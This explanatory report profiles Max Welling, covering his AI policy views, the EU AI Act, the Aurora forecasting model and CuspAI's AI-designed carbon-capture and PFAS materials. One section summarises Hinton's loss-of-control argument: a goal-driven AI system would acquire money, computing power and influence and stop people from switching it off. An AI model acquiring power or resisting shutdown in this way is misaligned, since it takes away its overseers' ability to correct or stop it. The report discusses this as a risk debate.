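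In September 2025, World Summit AI asked Welling for a nightmare scenario, "whether realistic or speculative". He chose dual use, the possibility that a tool made for good could also be used for harm, and gave platforms for designing medicines and materials as examples. He called for guardrails in the tools and for companies, researchers and regulators to continue working to keep the tools out of the wrong hands. He also warned against using AI to manipulate society or threaten democracy, and proposed more transparent and explainable systems and greater public awareness as remedies.

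When asked who could prevent all this, Welling answered "Everyone!" and said that AI companies have a responsibility to inform decision-makers about dual use. The interviewer also asked whether AGI was near and when it would arrive, and Welling said there is a lot of uncertainty around AI and gave no date.

The Dutch website Beste-ID announced a long interview with him on 16 November 2026. According to *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica* (Baijens, 2026), he discusses the state of AI and its disruptive effects, opportunities and dangers. The announcement quotes him as saying, in Dutch, that "we are in the middle of a revolution".

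### Research policy in Europe

Welling's policy work has mostly concerned Europe's ability to do leading research. In the *ELLIS Open Letter* (April 2018), European machine-learning researchers wrote that Europe was not keeping up with North America and China, and that universities were struggling to retain their best scientists. They proposed ELLIS, which would set up laboratories in several countries, each with about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that would rise to €30 million over ten years. Researchers would be free to found start-ups, in which ELLIS would keep a modest share.

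Welling was one of the researchers who founded the ELLIS Society on 6 December 2018, and he served on its founding board, according to his TWIML AI biography. "To maintain prosperity and European values, Europe must act now," Welling, then a vice-president at Qualcomm, said in the announcement, *ELLIS Society Founded* (2018). Qualcomm supported the ELLIS plan, as did Hinton, who urged Europe to focus its major AI investments on deep learning.

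Welling set out a fuller programme in his October 2023 slides. He listed the main conditions for success as talent, computing power, data, ethical frameworks, the participation of government and business, and venture capital for start-ups. He wanted to concentrate resources in a "CERN" for AI, after the particle-physics laboratory that European countries fund together. He put the cost of very large models at €10 million to €100 million and asked whether Europe could compete. At those prices, an ELLIS laboratory's planned annual budget would pay for three of the cheapest models or less than a third of the most expensive.

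Physicists go to CERN to share machines that no single university could afford, while ELLIS connects laboratories in many places. Welling also recommended CLAIRE, another European network, which planned a central facility for visiting researchers. CLAIRE covers all branches of AI, whereas the ELLIS founders preferred to concentrate on machine learning.

A shared European laboratory could affect safety as well as prosperity. The ELLIS founders believed that Europe could help decide how AI changes the world only if it did some of the best research itself. But if the main danger is that companies and countries are racing to build systems they can't control, another well-funded competitor could increase that danger. The laboratory could reduce it by working on safety, although Welling doesn't specify in his slides what research it should do.

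### His proposal and the EU AI Act

When Welling proposed regulating applications by risk, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and governments disagreed about whether to regulate the underlying models as well. The final Act regulates applications by risk and also covers the models.

The Act's rules for applications are close to his proposal. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, such as selecting job applicants, and leaves most others largely alone. It treats pricing life and health insurance as high-risk but not pricing car insurance, a distinction similar to the one in his 2015 note. The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques and requires the disclosure of deepfakes. It doesn't cover military uses, so the ban on autonomous weapons that Welling supported would need separate rules.

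An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also added another rule for a particular application, a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

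The Act goes beyond Welling's proposal in its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

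Welling's 2023 slides mention models with about a trillion parameters and datasets of about a trillion words. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. With a trillion of each, this gives

6 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 6 × 10²⁴

operations, which is just below the threshold. With two trillion tokens, the same model would exceed it. Its developer would then have the extra duties whether customers used the model to write poems or to screen job applicants.

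One reason to regulate models is that firms building products on someone else's model usually can't examine how it was made. Another is that a fault in one model can spread to thousands of applications. But the number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of danger, because more efficient training can produce the same abilities with less computing.

Recent events have strengthened the case for rules that apply before release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have intensified a debate about who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. A rule limited to applications might not cover a system that its developer is still testing. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a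 possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear from Welling's one line on regulating applications whether he would oppose such tests.

### Loss of control or present harms?

Hinton, Welling's former supervisor and now an adviser to CuspAI, has emphasized the danger that AI will escape human control much more than Welling has. After winning the Nobel Prize, he warned that AI might "take control" and said that people have no experience dealing with things smarter than themselves, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*.

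The argument starts from a system that pursues a goal. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. If it is more capable than its supervisors, they may notice too late or fail to stop it. A disaster could happen this way without anyone wanting one. In November 2026, Hinton warned in The Guardian of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to NPO Radio 1's *De ‘Godfather van AI’ slaat alarm* (2026). *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that the spread of AI agents has increased fears of losing control.

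The Dutch computer scientist Felienne Hermans argues in *The robots are coming…* that people who warn of extinction from AI offer no realistic account of how it would happen. She contrasts them with climate activists, who support their warnings with data. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, calls Hinton's outlook unhelpful for dealing with the harm AI does to workers and society. Paul Verhagen, an analyst at a Dutch security institute, says in NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?* that the fundamental problem is the lack of democratic control over technology.

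Hermans is right that a general argument about goals and power can't show how likely extinction is. But it can give a reason for caution without explaining exactly how disaster would happen, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a champion without knowing which moves will beat them. The argument about priorities is convincing only where attention to one danger takes resources from another. Some measures could help with both, such as mandatory testing, which could reveal discrimination as well as attempts to evade supervision.

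Welling's statements mostly address the critics' concerns. He has spoken about privacy, jobs, manipulation and democracy. In 2015 he considered privacy and prediction more realistic threats in the short term, which leaves open what he expects in the longer term. His 2025 remedies for dual use aim to stop people from misusing AI, whereas Hinton's argument concerns a system that acts against everyone's wishes. More transparent systems could help with both problems, because supervisors might discover a system's goals. Welling does not answer Hinton's argument in any of these statements, although his 2015 question about uncontrolled acceleration raises a similar concern.

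Open letters don't establish Welling's position. Hinton signed the 2015 research letter and is the first signatory listed on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Welling is not among the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter or the names at the top of the 2023 statement, but these are small selections from much longer lists.

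It is also unconfirmed whether he signed two other appeals from the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 the institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed, according to TIME's *Max Tegmark*. Its 2025 statement, with over 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

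Even if Welling's signature on the 2015 letter were confirmed, it would be weak evidence of his view on extinction risk. Yann LeCun signed the letter, and he has publicly dismissed the fears that Hinton now expresses. LeCun and Hinton both advise CuspAI, according to Computable.

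## What is his case for AI in science, and what has it delivered?

Welling argues that AI can greatly speed up the search for new materials, and that the world needs better materials to limit climate change. At Microsoft he contributed to Aurora, a forecasting model that matched or beat conventional systems on most measures. His company CuspAI has helped build a large open dataset for carbon capture and has designed about 20 candidate materials for removing pollutants from water. Those designs had not yet been tested in the laboratory when CuspAI's partner announced them in May 2026.

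### The argument

Chemists can calculate how a material will behave before anyone makes it. The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics. It is accurate enough for many purposes but slow. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the size of a structure makes the calculation about eight times as long. A machine-learned force field avoids most of this work. Researchers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms, train a neural network to reproduce the energies and forces, and then use the network in place of DFT.

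Even a fast network can't check every possible structure. One of CuspAI's searches covered about 300 trillion, according to Kemira's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026), a press release from the Finnish chemicals company that commissioned the search. At one second per structure, a single computer would need 9.5 million years to check them all. A generative model can instead start from a wanted property and propose structures that are likely to have it, leaving far fewer candidates to check.

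In Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials* (February 2026), Welling credited successes in protein folding and machine-learned force fields with drawing people into the field. He compared his goal to a web search engine. A chemist would type in the properties they want and get back a list of candidates, including molecules that nobody has made.

He also argued that almost every technology depends on materials. Chipmakers can barely shrink components any further, so they need new materials to keep improving chips. Batteries, fuel cells and solar panels depend on them too. But his main motive was climate change, which he thought was proving hard to solve through politics. To keep warming to two degrees, he said, people must cut emissions to zero by 2050 and then spend another 50 to 100 years removing carbon dioxide from the air at about half the current rate of emissions.

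### Microsoft and the Aurora model

Microsoft set up its AI4Science research team in 2022 to apply machine learning to the natural sciences. Welling led the company's Amsterdam lab until autumn 2023 and was also a Distinguished Scientist in AI4Science, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has invested in CuspAI, says he helped lead Microsoft's research on AI for scientific discovery.

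One result Welling worked on was Aurora, which Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues introduced in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024). They credit him, one of 18 authors, with helping to conceive the project and some of its early development.

Aurora is a neural network with 1.3 billion parameters. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the state now and six hours ago. The user feeds each prediction back in to get the next one, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The team first trained it on more than a million hours of weather observations, forecasts and climate simulations, which took 32 processors about two and a half weeks. They then fine-tuned it for particular tasks with a second round of training, which used a smaller dataset and less computing power.

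Air pollution was a hard test because good data were scarce. Europe's Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS) forecasts it by simulating the chemistry of the air, which takes about ten times as much computing power as forecasting the weather alone. Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora on CAMS data up to May 2022, including older, lower-quality records, and tested it on the following six months. Aurora was at least as accurate as CAMS on 74 per cent of targets, each a combination of pollutant, altitude and time ahead. For forecasts three days ahead, it was at least as accurate on 89 per cent. CAMS was better at forecasting ozone in the very high atmosphere and pollutants near the ground twelve hours ahead.

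Aurora needs about 1.1 seconds on one processor for each hour of forecast, so a five-day forecast takes about 132 seconds. The team estimates that this is about 50,000 times faster than CAMS. Aurora also predicted a severe sandstorm in Iraq a day ahead, about as accurately as CAMS did. A network trained only on the pollution data, without the first round of training, did much worse.

Other versions of Aurora beat seven centres' official forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks, and outperformed a leading weather model on 92 per cent of targets. The weather version's wind and temperature forecasts were also better when checked against more than 13,000 weather stations. The pollution test was less independent, because it compared forecasts with CAMS's own best estimate of past conditions.

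Aurora still depends on conventional science. It learned from decades of physics-based simulation, and each forecast starts from conditions that a conventional system has estimated. Its accuracy improved by about 6 per cent for each tenfold increase in model size, and more varied data also helped, which supports the case for scaling that Welling accepts where data are plentiful. Other researchers are still building on Aurora. *Xaurora* (October 2026) turns it into a generative model with only small changes to the network.

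### How CuspAI searches for a material

Welling founded CuspAI with Chad Edwards, a British chemist and former commercial leader of the quantum-computing company Cambridge Quantum. Hinton joined as an adviser at the start. Computable reports that LeCun, the materials scientist Kristin Persson and the AI policy expert Verity Harding followed. Aron Walsh became chief scientific officer in January 2026, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI*.

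Capturing carbon dioxide from air shows how the method works. The search begins with a target property. Only about 420 in every million molecules of air are carbon dioxide, so the material has to hold on to them while letting nitrogen, oxygen and water pass. Chemists measure this attraction by the adsorption energy:

E(adsorption) = E(material with gas) − E(empty material) − E(gas)

A negative value means the gas sticks. At room temperature, each extra 0.1 electronvolts (eV) of attraction makes the material hold the gas about 49 times as strongly. If the attraction is too weak, the material catches almost nothing, and if it is too strong, the operator has to pay for a lot of heat to release the gas every time the material is reused.

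Next, a generative model proposes metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals whose inventors won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, including Welling, describe CuspAI's generator in *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (2025). The generator is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It writes each framework as a sequence that starts with a layout, followed by the metal nodes and then the organic links. With 1,000 layouts, 500 nodes and 10,000 links to choose from, a framework with one kind of node and two link positions could take 50 trillion forms.

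The screening starts with quick tests and moves to slower ones. For the dataset, CuspAI generated 53,000 structures, simulated them at room temperature and rejected any that collapsed or flew apart. It also removed those with faulty chemistry, unsuitable pores or too many atoms, which left 4,000. It then chose the 460 of those that would add the most variety to the dataset and refined them with DFT calculations. If DFT took a day per structure, one machine would need 145 years for all 53,000 but 15 months for 460. In a search for a product, machine-learned force fields would do much of the screening between the quick tests and DFT, and candidates would advance based on performance rather than variety.

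Kleiner Perkins, an American investor in CuspAI, says the company's system also simulates whether a laboratory could make each material it designs. In *CuspAI*, the firm's account of its investment, Coyne (2026) calls this the hard part and adds that earlier AI systems often proposed materials that no laboratory could make.

Chemists then synthesise the best candidates, test them and feed the results back into the models. In the Latent Space interview, Welling said that CuspAI had so far left experiments to the end. He now wants to connect the software to laboratories that can run many experiments quickly, and to think of these laboratories as a "physics processing unit". A data centre approximates what a material will do, while an experiment makes nature compute the exact answer. He called nature the fastest computer possible, but "a bit hard to program".

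DFT makes errors of its own, and a network trained on DFT will learn them, so more computing won't remove them but an experiment can. The expensive experiments should therefore go where the models are least certain, which Bayesian methods help to identify. Welling mentioned a Bayesian optimiser as one kind of program that could run the process.

Welling expects people to stay involved for a long time. CuspAI's chemists first work through a problem by hand and then automate it step by step. Each new class of material needs different equipment and retrained models. He said he doesn't envision a "completely dark lab" that finds interesting materials by itself, and he doubted that anyone could automate the whole process within five years.

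### The carbon-capture dataset

CuspAI's most detailed public result is its part in Open DAC 2025, a dataset it made with Meta, Georgia Tech and other American institutions. The dataset contains nearly 60 million density functional theory calculations on about 15,000 metal-organic frameworks with carbon dioxide, water, nitrogen and oxygen. CuspAI contributed 460 generated frameworks and some of the calculations with many gas molecules. It also led a test of models trained on the dataset against published measurements.

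The dataset corrects an important error in its predecessor. Sriram, Choi and colleagues reported many promising materials among 8,400 MOFs in *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (2023). But a gas molecule can shift a framework into a more stable shape, which it keeps after the gas has gone, and the earlier figures counted the energy released by that change as part of the adsorption energy. If the adsorption energy appears to be −0.6 eV, but the empty framework's energy falls by 0.2 eV when it relaxes, the true figure is −0.4 eV. The correction weakened the typical attraction by more than 0.1 eV, enough to turn some apparently strong candidates into weak ones.

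In the new dataset, about 31 per cent of the arrangements with a single gas molecule show no net attraction, 64 per cent show weak attraction and 6 per cent show strong attraction. Sriram and colleagues also added amines, which are chemical groups known to attract carbon dioxide, to some of the frameworks. On average this strengthened the attraction to water about as much as the attraction to carbon dioxide, which is little help in humid air. But they had not made sure that the gas molecules were near the amines, so the result doesn't settle whether adding amines works.

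The best force field trained on the data is equivariant to rotation, like the networks Welling helped to develop. Its average error in adsorption energy is 0.077 eV, half that of the best 2023 model. At room temperature, an error of that size still changes the predicted strength of binding by a factor of about 20. For a few well-known MOFs that hold gases weakly, another of the new models predicted carbon dioxide uptake at low pressure to within a factor of about 1.8 of the measured values. Repeated laboratory measurements differ from one another by about as much. The models were poor at identifying which frameworks change shape substantially when they take up gas.

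All the new results are computed. The laboratory measurements came from earlier publications, and nobody made any of the 460 generated MOFs for the study. The researchers have released the data and models. Meta said the 2023 dataset was meant to give chemists a list of materials to make and try.

### The search for materials that remove PFAS

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that don't break down in the environment and can build up in the body. Water companies usually remove them with activated carbon. Kemira wanted a more selective and possibly longer-lasting material. It had to work in water containing less than one part per billion of PFAS, and be stable in water, affordable and possible to make.

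Kemira announced the result on 21 May 2026. In six months, CuspAI had designed more than 5,000 new MOFs and calculated their properties for three kinds of PFAS. The partners then chose about 20 for further development. The 300 trillion figure is the number of possible structures. Checking them all in six months would have meant about 19 million per second, so the system almost certainly examined only a tiny fraction.

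Kemira's announcement has "breakthrough" in its title but reports no synthesis or laboratory measurements. Testing comes in the next phase. In six months, CuspAI has shown that it can produce designs quickly for a demanding customer, but not yet that the designs remove PFAS.

### Funding

CuspAI raised $30 million in June 2024 and another $100 million in September 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firm NEA and Temasek, a Singaporean state investor. Fortune (2025), citing one source, put the valuation at $520 million. CuspAI declined to comment.

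The next round, in July 2026, raised $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI's US$450 Million Series B* (2026). The investors included Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Sovereign AI and the Dutch state investor Invest-NL. On the same day, CuspAI launched the AI Materials Foundry, a coalition of more than 45 companies and laboratories that will share data, computing power and equipment. Nvidia is supplying computing power and Meta is supplying a model for simulating atoms, according to Dina's *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (2026).

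These three rounds add up to $580 million, but Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026) gives the total as more than $670 million. According to Kemira's May announcement, CuspAI had already raised over $200 million, so the remaining $90 million or so probably came in after the September 2025 announcement.

Baijens gives an even larger total, €700 million. At the exchange rate in Dina's article, $670 million is only about €573 million. The Dutch figure may be the dollar total, rounded up and mistakenly given in euros.

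### Doubts about AI-designed materials

The best-known dispute about AI and new materials concerns other kinds of crystal. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. At the same time, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. In many cases the software had predicted an ordered arrangement of atoms, but the real sample was probably a known compound with the same atoms mixed at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the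 project's purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

MOFs have a similar problem. Other chemists found high rates of errors, such as metal atoms with implausible charges, in databases of supposedly ready-to-use structures. Sriram and colleagues replied that it is unclear how reliable such checks are, and that DFT had successfully refined every structure in their dataset. They kept the suspect structures but also released a version of the dataset without them.

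Their reply is reasonable for training data, since a network can learn from structures that nobody will ever make. It is a weaker defence of the structures as candidates, because a calculation can succeed on a material that can't exist in practice. Their own results also support some filtering. The model trained on filtered data was slightly worse at predicting adsorption energies overall, but better at matching laboratory measurements and much better on a test with frameworks that change shape.

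A candidate must pass several more stages before it reaches a factory. Suppose each of Kemira's 20 designs has a 30 per cent chance of being made successfully, then a 50 per cent chance of working in real water, then a 20 per cent chance of being cheap enough. Each has a 3 per cent chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 46 per cent if the designs succeed or fail independently. Faster design shortens discovery but not development. If discovery takes four years and development another eight, cutting discovery to six months reduces the total from 12 years to 8.5.

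eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* makes the same point about the PFAS designs: nobody has yet shown that they can be manufactured economically or work at industrial scale. Welling largely agrees about the difficulty. He told Latent Space that bringing a material into the real world is so complex that CuspAI only invests in a new direction once it has found an industrial partner. He hopes to have a breakthrough material before full automation and is pursuing one with a partner, but he didn't disclose what it is.

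Another obstacle to carbon capture is the energy and money needed to run it. Even a perfect process needs about 120 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne of carbon dioxide from air, and real plants need several times as much. Welling envisages removing half of today's emissions, or roughly 20 billion tonnes a year. Even a perfect process would need about 2,400 terawatt-hours a year for that, some 8 per cent of the world's current electricity use. A better material could bring plants closer to that minimum, but they would still have to move at least 1.3 million cubic metres of air per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the question of who pays would remain.

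Welling has a commercial interest in this case. Soon after CuspAI launched, he was spending four days a week there and one at the university, according to IO+'s *Investment of the month*. The most enthusiastic accounts of the company's results also come from the company itself, its customer and its investors. Welling has been more restrained than some of them. He avoids the word "superintelligence" because he doesn't want to oversell the technology. He also said in an interview that the large sums going into AI for science were creating "a new bubble", but later added that a real breakthrough material would show the field was more than a bubble.

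### Dual use

The user of a generative model sets its target, so the predictions that help a chemist avoid a harmful property could help someone else seek it. Welling named this danger in 2025 when he called for guardrails in design tools. The risk varies greatly between tools. A model of how gases behave in porous crystals is of little use to someone who wants to do harm, while a general model of chemistry could be more useful.

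Making a substance still takes skill, equipment and ingredients, and suppliers can check who is buying. Automated laboratories could lower these barriers. If CuspAI or its partners let customers order experiments through software, someone would need to check who the customers are and what they request. Welling wants chemists to choose among the candidates, which could provide such a check, although the reasons he gave in the interview were practical.

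Open publication makes control harder, because nobody can recall a dataset or model once others have copied it, but it also helps people find mistakes. After Meta and Georgia Tech released the 2023 carbon-capture data, outside chemists published criticisms of the structures, and the team added checks to the 2025 version. For data on gases in porous crystals, that benefit probably outweighs the risk. A company with a more general design tool could publish its test results and methods while restricting access to the tool.
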